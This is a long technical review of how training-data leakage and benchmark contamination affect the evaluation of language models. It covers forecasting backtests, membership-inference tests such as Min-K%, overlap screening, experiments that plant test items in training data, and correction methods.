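None of the jumps was statistically significant, but GPT-5.5 showed a significant jump in a different test. ForecastBench archives forecasts that models submitted before the questions resolved, so these forecasts cannot contain leaked outcomes. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest with archived forecasts from two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage over them was 0.078 larger just before its cutoff than just after (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

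The archived forecasts are the better comparison for GPT-5.5. MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 both have cutoffs in January 2026, so they may have memorised the same outcomes from before December, and subtracting their scores would hide some of GPT-5.5's leakage. Moving the assumed cutoff 30 or 60 days later reduced the jump by about as much as expected if the true cutoff were 1 December. This also suggests the data OpenAI collected after the cutoff revealed few outcomes.

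GPT-5.5 probably had some leakage near its cutoff, but the jump of 0.078 is a rough estimate. Only 60 of the questions resolved before the cutoff. The same test also found a significant jump of 0.030 on 1 April 2026, a date when GPT-5.5 has no known cutoff, and related tests found false jumps as large as 0.048. With a window of 120 days on either side, GPT-5.5's jump was 0.061, and its confidence interval extended down to 0.024, so it overlaps with these false jumps. The estimate also applies only to questions near the cutoff, so it can't be used to adjust GPT-5.5's score on a whole backtest.

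Zhang and Stadie applied the difference-in-differences method to five models, with GPT-5 as the clean model and July 2025 as the dividing date. The adjustment reduced Qwen3.5's apparent gap, the largest of the five, from 0.060 to 0.020, and MiniMax-M3's from 0.039 to zero. None of the adjusted estimates was significantly above zero, and those for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 were significantly negative, at −0.034 and −0.031. False memories could explain the negative estimates, but it is more likely that GPT-5 was not a perfect match and the adjustment removed too much.

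The clearest evidence of leakage came from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems with known release dates. GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 percentage points higher on problems from before its October 2023 cutoff than on later ones, after subtracting the change for models with much later cutoffs. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the difference at its April 2024 cutoff was 9.5 points. Neither model showed a significant difference at the other dates tested. When Zhang and Stadie separated easy and hard problems, GPT-4o's result held, but Claude's fell to 7.9 points and was narrowly short of statistical significance.

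These results still don't give a corrected score for the whole benchmark. One method of extending GPT-4o's jump to all the earlier problems gave corrections from −10.5 to +17.2 percentage points, depending on the curve used. The same test on four newer models found no clear leakage at their cutoffs. For GPT-5 it gave a significant result of −11.9 points, probably because the comparison models improved more than GPT-5 did on the later problems. Zhang and Stadie accept that the test's assumptions failed there.

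### What a null result can rule out

Finding no significant leakage would be reassuring only if the test could have detected a realistic amount. In the experiment, the planted documents raised scores by 0.024 on average and produced a jump of 0.052 at the pretend cutoff. Both are below the detectable jump for all four models in the table, so the test could easily have missed leakage of that size in any of them.

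The top of a confidence interval is sometimes a better guide to how large a jump the data rule out, but only if the comparison model is suitable. GPT-5.5's interval in the table would rule out a jump larger than 0.070, yet the test with archived forecasts estimated 0.078. For GPT-5.4, the table would rule out anything above 0.007, while the archived forecasts gave an estimate of 0.037 with an interval from −0.015 to 0.158. Testers should check such an upper limit against another comparison before relying on it.

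Even a much larger test of this kind would miss some leakage. Qwen3.5's documentation gives its cutoff only as 2026, so the model could have memorised outcomes from both before and after July 2025. If memory helped equally in both periods, the difference between them would be zero. Zhang and Stadie tried other dividing dates up to six months earlier or later, but those could all fall within the training period too. The test can therefore show that leakage didn't differ much between the periods, but not that there was little of it.

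### Other estimates

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Zhang and Stadie or an independent replication of their estimates yet. Li and colleagues' scores allow a rough comparison, treating the larger Qwen model as uncontaminated. Subtracting its change in score between the two periods from those of the four Claude models gives leakage estimates between −0.010 and 0.011. These estimates don't suggest a large effect, but Qwen is a much weaker model, and the Claude models may have memorised outcomes in both periods.

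In the earlier period, the Claude models did at least as well on the most heavily traded questions as on the least traded ones, but in the later period they did worse on the most heavily traded questions. Li and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the outcomes of prominent events. However, the larger Qwen model shows the same pattern, and it could not have memorised most of the outcomes in either period. A change in the questions is a more likely explanation.

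*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), an earlier paper co-written by Zhang and Stadie, measures leakage within the forecast itself. It divides a model's written reasons into separate claims, identifies those that rely on information from after the as-of date, and estimates how much each claim affected the forecast using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. This can show a tester which leaked fact influenced a particular forecast. But it doesn't measure how much the leak improved the Brier score, and it can't detect a memory that affects the probability without appearing in the written reasons.

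In finance, *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) separates how much a model has memorised from how much of that memory it uses. For each company and period, it estimates how well the model can recall the actual result. It then tests whether forecasts based on news headlines contain more leakage where recall is stronger. If they don't, the model may have memorised the outcomes without using them. This method compares companies as well as dates, so it depends less on an exact training cutoff. But models probably recall results for large companies best, and they also have more legitimate information about those companies, so a tester would still need to separate memorised results from background knowledge.

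## How can one test whether a model has seen a text or an outcome?

Whether a model was trained on a particular text is a separate question from whether it has learned how an event turned out. A model may have trained on a report of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize without retaining the winner's name, or it may have learned the name from an article that no tester thought to look for. A backtest is spoiled if the model has learned the outcome, but testers have often looked for particular texts instead.

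### Searching the training data

Anyone with access to a model's training data can check whether it contains short sequences from each test item, a method known as overlap screening. OpenAI counted a GPT-3 test item as contaminated if it shared 13 consecutive words with the training data, while for PaLM, Google required 70% of an item's eight-word sequences to match, according to Shi, Ajith and colleagues in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023). For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for matches of 50 characters.

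Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, also use 50-character sequences, one starting at each word of the test item. They call the item clean if the corpus contains fewer than 20% of the sequences, dirty if it contains at least 80%, and suspicious in between. For example, if 10 of a question's 40 sequences occur in the corpus, the overlap is 25% and the question is suspicious. They built a search index for 46 terabytes of text, including three Common Crawl releases from early 2025.

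An index can also be used to count exactly how often a phrase occurs. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes one based on a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted like a dictionary by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, so the program only has to find the first and the last. Counting a phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The related tool *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a model's output and finds matching text in its training data.

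A match doesn't prove that the model trained on the same document, because different documents share many ordinary phrases. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) compared the Pile's training data with Wikipedia articles that its developers had held out. On average, 39.3% of the seven-word sequences in these articles still appeared in the training data (another passage in the paper gives 32.5%).

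Finding no exact copy of a text in the training data doesn't prove much about whether the model has seen its content. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. It still completed about 40% of them, mostly because the data contained near-copies or shorter pieces, or because the passage followed a predictable pattern such as counting. A stricter filter, which also deleted partial matches, reduced this to about 1%.

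The answers to forecasting questions seldom appear in the wording of the test, so it is better to search for the outcome itself. The *Infini-gram* index can retrieve documents that contain several phrases, so a tester could find every document that mentions both "Nihon Hidankyo" and "Nobel Peace Prize" and check whether any of them reports the award. Such a search probably gives the most direct evidence available, but it requires an open corpus, and the largest AI companies don't publish theirs.

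### Min-K%: inferring membership from unlikely words

Without the corpus, a tester can try membership inference, which uses the probabilities that a model gives to the words of a text. Cheng and colleagues' method for dating Wikipedia versions averages over all the tokens. Shi and colleagues proposed looking only at the least likely ones, on the theory that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words the model would not have predicted, while a text from the training data contains fewer. Their score is called Min-K%:

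Min-K% = (1/*E*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ, summed over the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities

Here *E* is the number of tokens in that group and *p*ᵢ is the probability of each token, given the text before it. Shi and colleagues set *k* to 20 after trying several values. A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data.

Take the sentence "The committee gave the 2024 prize to Nihon Hidankyo." Counting each word and the full stop as one token, it has ten tokens, so the score depends on the two least likely. Suppose these are "2024" and "Nihon", with the following made-up probabilities:

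| | Model trained on the sentence | Model not trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "2024" | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Probability of "Nihon" | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Min-K% score | −2.65 | −5.41 |

With a threshold of −4, the tester would classify both models correctly. But a third model, trained on other reports of the award but not on this sentence, might also give "Nihon" a fairly high probability and pass the threshold. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the model had seen the text, though a forecasting researcher would be right to worry that it had seen the outcome.

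### WikiMIA and the problem of old and new texts

To test Min-K%, Shi and colleagues needed texts that a model had certainly seen and texts that it had certainly not seen. They built a test set called WikiMIA from Wikipedia pages about events. The 394 "unseen" pages and the events they covered all dated from after 1 January 2023. The 394 "seen" pages dated from before 2017. A model released between those dates could not have trained on the new pages and had probably trained on the old ones, since most developers use Wikipedia.

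The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen seen text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Min-K% averaged an AUC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for perplexity.

The seen pages are all older than the unseen pages, so Min-K% could separate the two groups by their period alone. A page from 2023 mentions people, products and events that were rare or unknown in earlier text, so a model trained earlier will give some of the page's words low probabilities. A tester who used the same threshold on an old article that the model had never seen might wrongly conclude that the article was in the training data.

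Duan and colleagues tested this objection on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. When the seen and unseen Wikipedia articles came from the same period, Min-K% had an AUC of only 0.517 on the largest model. They then kept the model and the seen articles the same but replaced the unseen articles with ones created from August 2023 onwards, and the AUC rose to 0.719. The newer articles shared far fewer seven-word sequences with the training data (13.9%). Duan and colleagues conclude that thresholds set this way "end up testing for temporal shift rather than membership". *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) independently reached the same conclusion about Min-K%.

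They couldn't reproduce Shi and colleagues' exact set-up, so they left open whether the difference in dates explained all of the original result. But Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) that a simple classifier trained on which words each page contained can do very well on WikiMIA without using a language model. It identified 94.7% of the old pages while wrongly flagging 5% of the new ones. At the same error rate, the best published membership test identified 43.2%, and just looking for dates in the text identified 52.3%.

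Choosing texts closer in date helps but may not be enough. Das and colleagues found that scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February 2023 to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that March, or a formatting term from a conference with a March deadline.

Min-K% had some success in a fairer test than WikiMIA, also run by Shi and colleagues. They mixed some questions from four benchmarks into a small training set and held back others from the same benchmarks. After they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on this set, Min-K% separated the two groups of questions with an average AUC of 0.86. But this was a short extra round of training on 27 million tokens. When they cut the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model, to a tenth, the AUC for one benchmark dropped from 0.91 to 0.64. Detection is likely to be harder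 still when a text appears once among trillions of tokens.

The cleanest test so far supports that view. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the texts used just before and just after a given point in training should be alike in period and style. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used copies of Pythia models saved partway through training to compare texts already used in training with texts not yet used. Classifiers given only the text scored close to 0.5, or chance, as expected if the two sets were alike. All six membership tests, including Min-K%, also scored close to 0.5 on every model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

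Larger models memorise more, so these results may not hold for the biggest commercial models. Wang and colleagues also note that stronger methods can succeed if the tester trains many comparison models, which is extremely expensive. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) recommend testing many documents together. That could show whether a developer used a newspaper's archive, for example, but a forecasting researcher usually needs to know about one event.

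Membership tests also tend to miss rewordings. When Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with words of similar meaning, two membership tests set to a 5% false-alarm rate flagged only 0.5% to 3.0% of the altered texts. The replacements presumably left most of the facts in those texts unchanged.

### Asking about an outcome with only a date

To test for knowledge of an outcome, one can ask about it directly while withholding everything that would help with a legitimate forecast. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* does this for company results. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. They told the model to answer "up", "down" or, if it did not recall, "unknown". They then read off the probability of each answer and defined the model's lookahead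 propensity as:

Lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

The value is near 1 when the model almost always gives a direction and near 0 when it almost always answers "unknown".

In one example, a model was asked whether Amazon's capital expenditure had risen or fallen in the third quarter of 2020. It gave "up" a probability of about 0.97, and spending had risen from 5.5% to 9.0% of the company's assets. The answer could come from memory, but anyone who knew that Amazon was expanding quickly during the pandemic might have guessed the same. Lookahead propensity measures whether the model commits to an answer, regardless of whether the answer is right, so a model that gave "up" a high probability every time would also score near 1.

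The averages are more convincing. For share prices, the mean lookahead propensity reached about 0.88 in 2020, a year of heavy market coverage. It fell almost to zero after the model's December 2023 cutoff, and none of the 7,806 queries about 2024 scored above 0.0001. Before the cutoff, the difference between P(up) and P(down) predicted the actual return in the half of cases with the higher lookahead propensity, but not in the other half. For capital expenditure, the model seldom answered that it knew the outcome, and 96.3% of the scores were below 0.2, so Amazon was an unusual case.

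The sharp fall may also have occurred because developers often train models to decline questions about events after their cutoffs. This would lower the score even if some later text had got into the training data. The form of a question can also make a large difference, as GPT-4's answers about the 2022 Oscars showed. A high lookahead propensity backed by correct answers is therefore good evidence of memory, but a low one is weaker evidence against it.

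### From remembering an outcome to using it

The lookahead paper uses *L* for how strongly the model has memorised an outcome and *γ* for how much of that memory gets into its forecasts:

Forecast = *μ* + *γLε*

*μ* is the predictable part of the outcome and *ε* is the unpredictable part, as in Sarkar and Vafa's equation. The formula is equivalent to Zhang and Stadie's for a leaked forecast, with *γL* in place of *w*. If either *γ* or *L* is zero, the forecast contains no leakage.

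To test whether *γ* was above zero, the researchers had the model rate 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for a company's shares, then compared the ratings with the next day's returns. Where lookahead propensity was 0, a rating one step higher was associated with a return 0.141 percentage points higher. Where it was 1, the difference was 0.303 points. In a second test, the model's forecasts of capital expenditure from earnings calls were also more accurate where lookahead propensity was higher, though the effect was smaller.

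The pattern was not statistically significant after the cutoff, and the researchers take this as confirmation that memory had caused it. This is weak evidence, because lookahead propensity was almost zero for every company by then, so there was hardly any variation to test. The model's ratings of headlines still predicted returns in 2024, so it had some ability that didn't come from remembering those returns.

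### Federal Reserve texts and GDP growth

*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested the same models for memory of texts and of outcomes, then checked whether memory improved a forecast. It used 429 statements and sets of minutes published between 2000 and 2026 by the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates.

Their main test of outcomes used only dates. For each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, they asked the model whether US economic growth, as first reported, was above or below an annual rate of 2%. They scored each answer by how much more probable "above" was than "below". The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen strong quarter (above 2%) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen weak one (below 2%). For example, with three strong quarters and two weak ones, a model that ranks four of the six pairs correctly has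 an AUC of 0.67.

For comparison, they used ChronoGPT, a family of small models with a separate version for each year-end training cutoff. They put each question to a version whose training text ended before the outcome was known, so it could not have seen the answer. They also tested individual versions, each with a fixed cutoff, on all the questions.

| Model | AUC | Difference from memory-free ChronoGPT (95% interval) |
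|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, memory-free | 0.48 | – |
| ChronoGPT, 2011 cutoff | 0.64 | 0.15 (−0.01 to 0.32) |
| ChronoGPT, 2024 cutoff | 0.64 | 0.15 (−0.03 to 0.34) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.66 | 0.17 (0.00 to 0.33) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.76 | 0.28 (0.13 to 0.41) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.31 (0.14 to 0.47) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.79 | 0.31 (0.15 to 0.47) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.30 (0.15 to 0.45) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.75 | 0.27 (0.11 to 0.41) |
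| Mistral-7B | 0.83 | 0.35 (0.20 to 0.50) |

Arunkumar and colleagues cite the 2011 version's score of 0.64 as proof that a model can beat 0.5 without knowing the outcomes. The score slightly overstates the case, because that version could have read the outcomes of 47 of the 100 quarters. On the other 53 it scored 0.59, with an interval that includes 0.5. But the version with a 2015 cutoff scored 0.66 on the 37 quarters whose outcomes it could not have known, with an interval that starts at 0.52.

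A model can rank many pairs correctly by associating certain dates with growth, for instance if it tends to give later years higher scores and growth happens to be strong more often in those years. A second test showed the same problem more clearly. Memory-free versions of another dated model, DatedGPT, scored 0.79 on 31 decisions when asked whether the Committee had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date. Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't explain this score and drew no conclusions from the test.

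On the growth questions, six of the seven modern models did significantly better than the memory-free ChronoGPT, even after a correction for the seven comparisons. This is good evidence that they remembered something about past growth. They seem to have remembered which years were strong. Within a single year, their scores for telling strong quarters from weak ones were only 0.53 to 0.62, and none was significantly above chance.

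The modern models are also mostly larger than ChronoGPT and trained on more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cutoff. None of them was significantly better than the 2024 version of ChronoGPT after the same correction. That version could have been trained on text about every outcome but one, so it's unclear whether the larger models have memorized more than a small model with similar access. The fixed versions also didn't do significantly better on quarters before their own cutoffs than on later ones, but the samples were too small to rule out some memorization.

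### Which Federal Reserve texts were in the data?

OLMo-2's training data is open, so Arunkumar and colleagues could check directly whether it included the documents. The Committee repeats whole sentences from one statement to the next, so the researchers selected up to three 14-word sequences from each document that had not appeared in any earlier one. They then searched for these sequences using the *Infini-gram* index.

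The search found 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and none from 2023 or later. The latest one found was the statement of 2 November 2022, although the model's documentation gives a cutoff of December 2023. As with the old Wikipedia dumps in other corpora, one source ended long before the reported cutoff. The model could still have learned about interest rates and growth in 2023 from news articles. The search also covered only the first stage of pretraining, and later stages may have added newer text.

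These counts allowed a direct check of Min-K%. Across all the documents, it distinguished those found in the corpus from those not found with an AUC of 0.77. But the documents found were mostly older and far more often statements than minutes. Among documents of the same type and year, the AUC was 0.54, not significantly different from guessing. Duan and colleagues' objection therefore applied here too, and differences in document type, as well as period, had inflated the overall AUC.

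### Did the memory improve the forecasts?

Finally, Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether the models' memory helped estimate economic growth in the current quarter, before the official figure came out. Their forecasting system used 11 monthly indicators, such as employment and industrial production, as published at the time. Each language model also read the latest Federal Reserve document and rated it on five points, including inflation risk and the outlook for interest rates. The system made 150 monthly estimates for 50 quarters between 2012 and 2024, leaving out two pandemic quarters.

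The root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, was 1.962 with ratings from the memory-free ChronoGPT and 1.895 with ratings from Qwen2.5-14B, an improvement of 3.4%. Across the seven modern models and the 2024 version of ChronoGPT, the error ranged from 0.9% higher to 3.4% lower than with the memory-free model. The test could reliably detect only improvements of about 9% to 13%, so we can't tell from it whether memory helped a little or not at all.

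The results also depended on a few unusual quarters. With 2021 excluded, all of these models did worse than the memory-free one, by 0.3% to 5.1%. Memory is unlikely to explain this, because the 2011 version of ChronoGPT, which could not have known any of these outcomes, also lost its small advantage.

The system was poorly suited to measuring the value of memory, because predicting the average of past growth gave an error of 1.890, slightly lower than that of any version that used a language model. For inflation, the system was much better than a simple average, but the same eight models ranged from 4.2% worse to 0.9% better, and no difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. The ratings didn't significantly improve professional forecasts either.

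This is compatible with the results for share prices, because that study had tens of thousands of headlines about individual companies, while this one had 50 quarters of a single economy. A tester who compares only forecast accuracy on such a short series could easily miss leakage of a few per cent.

### Choosing a test

The choice of test depends on the question and on what the tester has access to:

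| Question | Suitable test | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this text in the training data? | Overlap screening or exact counts | The corpus | Misses rewordings; ordinary phrases also match |
| Was this text probably in undisclosed training data? | Min-K% or another membership test | Token probabilities, and comparison texts of the same period and type | Close to guessing for single texts in the cleanest tests |
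| Does the model know this outcome? | A query with only a name or date | Answer probabilities, and a memory-free model for comparison | Good guesses look like memory, and refusals can hide it |
| Does memory improve the forecasts? | Accuracy compared with recall, or with a memory-free model | Many separate outcomes | Misses small effects in short series |

When a commercial model's training data is undisclosed, asking it about outcomes is the most useful of these tests to run before a backtest. The tester should put the same questions to a model with no memory of the outcomes, because an AUC of 0.64 may reflect only a chance association between dates and results. If the tested model does clearly better, it is safest to leave the period those questions cover out of the backtest.

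## How do Wikipedia and web text distort benchmarks that are not about forecasting?

In forecasting, any report of the outcome contaminates the test. For tests of reading, reasoning or programming, what counts as contamination is less clear. A model may have read a test's source material but not its answers, or a question that resembles a test item without matching it. Researchers have measured the effect of clear-cut contamination quite precisely by planting test items in training data a known number of times.

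### Tests made from Wikipedia

OpenAI had planned to use several standard test sets to measure how well GPT-3 predicted the text of Wikipedia articles. It dropped these tests because the training data already contained nearly all of the text the model would have had to predict, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

Contamination was harder to judge in reading tests, where each item gives the model a passage, often from Wikipedia, and a question that the passage answers. The developers' overlap check flagged many items, but a closer look found only the passages in the training data, not the questions or answers. The developers still reported the scores, which was reasonable because the test gives every model the passage anyway. Prior training on a passage could still help a little, for example if it lets the model use a detail it would otherwise miss in a long text.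 A tester can check for this by asking the questions without the passages. Any score above guessing must then come from prior knowledge or from clues in the wording.

For other tests, the developers compared the score on all items with the score on a "clean" subset that didn't overlap with the training data. On a German–English translation test, they flagged 25% of the items and estimated an effect of 1 to 2 points of BLEU, a translation score out of 100. They put an asterisk beside their result on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. PIQA's item writers drew on web pages that were in the training data, although the test came out after OpenAI had collected that data and its creators kept the answers private.

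This comparison assumes that the overlapping items are as hard as the rest. If item writers tend to copy easy material from the web, the clean subset will be harder, and the model will do worse on it even if it has memorised nothing.

### Tests made from other web pages

HellaSwag asks a model to choose which of four endings continues a passage. Some passages come from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides, and others from video captions. In a WikiHow item, the correct ending comes from the web page, so a model that trained on the page has seen the answer even if nobody put the test online.

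Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French and English models, measured how much this helps. They searched the training data of the open model OLMo-2 for the last sentence of each WikiHow prompt followed by the correct ending, and found an exact match for 19% of the items. The table gives the accuracy of five of the eight models they tested:

| Model | Video captions | All WikiHow items | WikiHow items found in OLMo-2's data |
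|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.2% | 77.7% | 79.6% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 59.7% | 72.4% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.3% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 53.3% | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Gaperon-Young-1.5B | 48.8% | 53.8% | 55.9% |

OLMo-2 scored 4.3 points higher on the matched items than on WikiHow items overall. The other seven models scored 0.5 to 2.6 points higher, so the matched items were probably a little easier. OLMo-2 may therefore have gained roughly two to four points from having the exact text in its training data. The gain could be larger, because the other models may have trained on the same pages.

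### Copies of test questions on the web

MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, has leaked more directly. Godey and colleagues found an educational website with a large part of its electrical engineering questions, including answers and explanations. The site is in DCLM, a public collection of web text used to train OLMo-2. MMLU's creators may have taken the questions from the site, but either way the training data contains test questions with their answers.

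They then searched for the text of every MMLU question and found 24% of them in OLMo-2's training data, compared with 1% for its predecessor, OLMo-1. Both figures are rough, because the search missed questions with different formatting and counted meaningless matches such as "Which of the following statements is true?" The search also covered only the questions, and a question without its answer wouldn't usually count as contamination under Palavalli and colleagues' definition.

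OLMo-2-7B scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the others. But all ten models in the comparison, including several with quite different training data, did better on those questions, by 3.8 to 8.5 points. The models may all have read the same websites, or the questions that appear on many websites may be easier, and these scores can't show which explanation is right.

The rise from 1% to 24% may be partly due to the filters that developers use to select high-quality web pages. To test this, Godey and colleagues took 35 items from MMLU and two other tests, added the answers, and mixed them into a sample of almost 100,000 web documents. They then ranked all the documents by quality with four filters. The filter behind DCLM ranked every item from MMLU and from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, in the top 5%. Its developers had trained it to score highly both instructions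 with answers and posts from a forum where people explain things simply, and a test question with a worked solution looks much like these.

Suppose ten documents in a million contain leaked test items. If a developer uses a filter to keep only the top-scoring 5% and all ten get through, they are now ten in 50,000, which is 20 times their original share. The effect depends on the filter. A filter that Godey and colleagues trained to select for general writing quality did not noticeably favour test items.

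Developers have little incentive to remove leaked items. Godey and colleagues decided not to clean their data because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers had not cleaned theirs thoroughly. They also deliberately trained one version of their model on test sets. Even when these made up 75% of the data in the final stage of training, the model only moderately outperformed comparable open models.

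### Planting test items in training data

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, directly measured how much leaked items raise scores by training pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text plus extra material that included questions and answers from MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and other tests. They randomly gave each item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, so hard questions were as likely as easy ones to get many copies.

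Zhang and Stadie later used these models to check their own methods. They compared the largest pair, with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training text, on four of the tests:

| Copies of each item | Accuracy compared with the clean model | Gain over items with no copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 points | – |
| 1 | −1.0 | 1.2 points |
| 4 | +5.3 | 7.5 |
| 16 | +18.6 | 20.8 |
| 64 | +35.8 | 38.0 |
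| 256 | +38.1 | 40.3 |

Sixteen copies raised accuracy by about 21 points and 256 copies by about 40. The gain levelled off after 64 copies, presumably because the model was already getting most of these questions right.

The effect of each copy depends on how much other text the model is trained on. When Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 500 billion, the same number of copies had a larger effect on nearly every task, and a single copy raised scores on three of the tests. If only the copies' share of the training data mattered, 16 copies in 500 billion tokens would be equivalent to 320 copies in the 10 trillion or more that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. But larger models also memorise text after fewer repetitions, so fewer copies would probably have the same effect on a commercial model.

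The effect of leaked test items also depends on when they appear in training. In a set of smaller models, items that appeared only in the first quarter of training had no lasting effect, while items that appeared only in the last quarter had more effect than the same number spread throughout. Leaked items therefore distort results most when they are in the carefully selected text that developers add near the end of training.

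Training on some items from a test mostly didn't improve scores on the other items. Those scores rose slightly for PopQA, a trivia test, and in some versions of HellaSwag, but fell for WinoGrande, where the task is to identify what a pronoun refers to. These models' higher scores therefore came almost entirely from remembering particular answers.

### Correcting a contaminated score

The Hubble models also show how far a reported score can be from the true one. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, drew many sets of 500 MMLU questions in which 30% had leaked. They compared the contaminated score with the clean model's score on the same questions and tried several corrections. The table gives the typical error in percentage points (the root-mean-square error):

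| Leaked questions | No correction | Giving less weight to memorised items | Also estimating the answers without leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard ones, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

As with forecasts, leakage matters most when the model would otherwise have been wrong. The score hardly changes if only easy questions leak, and correcting for the leak then makes it less accurate. If hard questions leak, the score is far too high, and giving the leaked questions less weight corrects only part of the error because most of the remaining questions are easy. OpenAI's comparison with a clean subset has the same weakness.

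The corrections depend on a membership test to estimate which items the model has memorised. Such tests did little better than chance on items that appeared once in the training data, but were almost perfect on items that appeared 64 or more times. This fits their poor results on ordinary training text, most of which doesn't appear dozens of times.

Wei, Li and colleagues propose calibrating the test by having developers plant a few items in the training data at known rates, which they call spiking. As few as ten items were enough for the simpler correction, and passages from Wikipedia worked about as well as items from the benchmark. The correction in the third column also requires a second model to estimate how hard each question is, which takes several hundred examples. The main obstacle is that only the developer can plant the items, and a developer with a flattering score has little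 reason to lower it. The experiment also covered only exact copies.

### Reworded questions

Filters that remove test items from training data mostly look for matching wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that set the same task as a test item in different words. For example, one problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data includes a different program that does the same thing.

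They searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its fine-tuning data, and had a language model judge the closest matches. They found at least one equivalent for every MBPP problem and for 76% of a set of CodeForces programming contest problems. They tried seven published or standard filters, including ones that OpenAI, Anthropic and Olmo 3's developers have described, and none removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents.

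It is debatable whether this is contamination. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a student who practised it before an exam would not be cheating. To find out whether a model learns a general skill or just the test from such examples, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but not on TrueDetective, a similar test used for comparison. They conclude that the model learned something specific to MuSR. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because TrueDetective may have been too hard for any improvement to show. The model scored only 28% on it, and guessing gives about 24%.

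In a more realistic version of the experiment, rewritten items made up 4 in every 10,000 training examples, the rate at which Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that equivalent items occur in real data. Scores on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points. The researchers found nothing resembling MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so their estimated rate must come from other tests. The experiment shows that a small amount of reworded material can raise a score, but it does not show that Olmo 3's own MuSR score is too high.

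Reworded test questions seem to help a model less when they are in its pretraining data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues pretrained a model on paraphrased MMLU questions, and it couldn't answer the originals. Planting a WinoGrande item in one format made the model less accurate on the same item in another format. *LeakScale* (2026) describes an experiment that, like the MuSR one, added the items after pretraining. The researchers trained two versions of each model on opposite halves of a benchmark, so each half had a version that hadn't seen it. Having seen an item still affected the results when they changed the wording and structure of the task. Late, concentrated training may therefore teach a model to use a leaked answer more flexibly, although the experiments also used different models and tests.

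Spiesberger and colleagues also found that at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in a dataset for one of the last stages of Olmo 3's training. The copies were there even though Olmo 3's developers, who reported a ZebraLogic score, had filtered their data. The developers have since fixed the error.

### Tests with new questions

Testers can avoid most copying by using questions that didn't exist when the model was trained. LiveCodeBench regularly collects new programming problems from sites such as LeetCode and records their release dates, so testers can score each model only on problems released after its training cutoff. Testers also used these dates to detect a drop in GPT-4o's accuracy at its cutoff.

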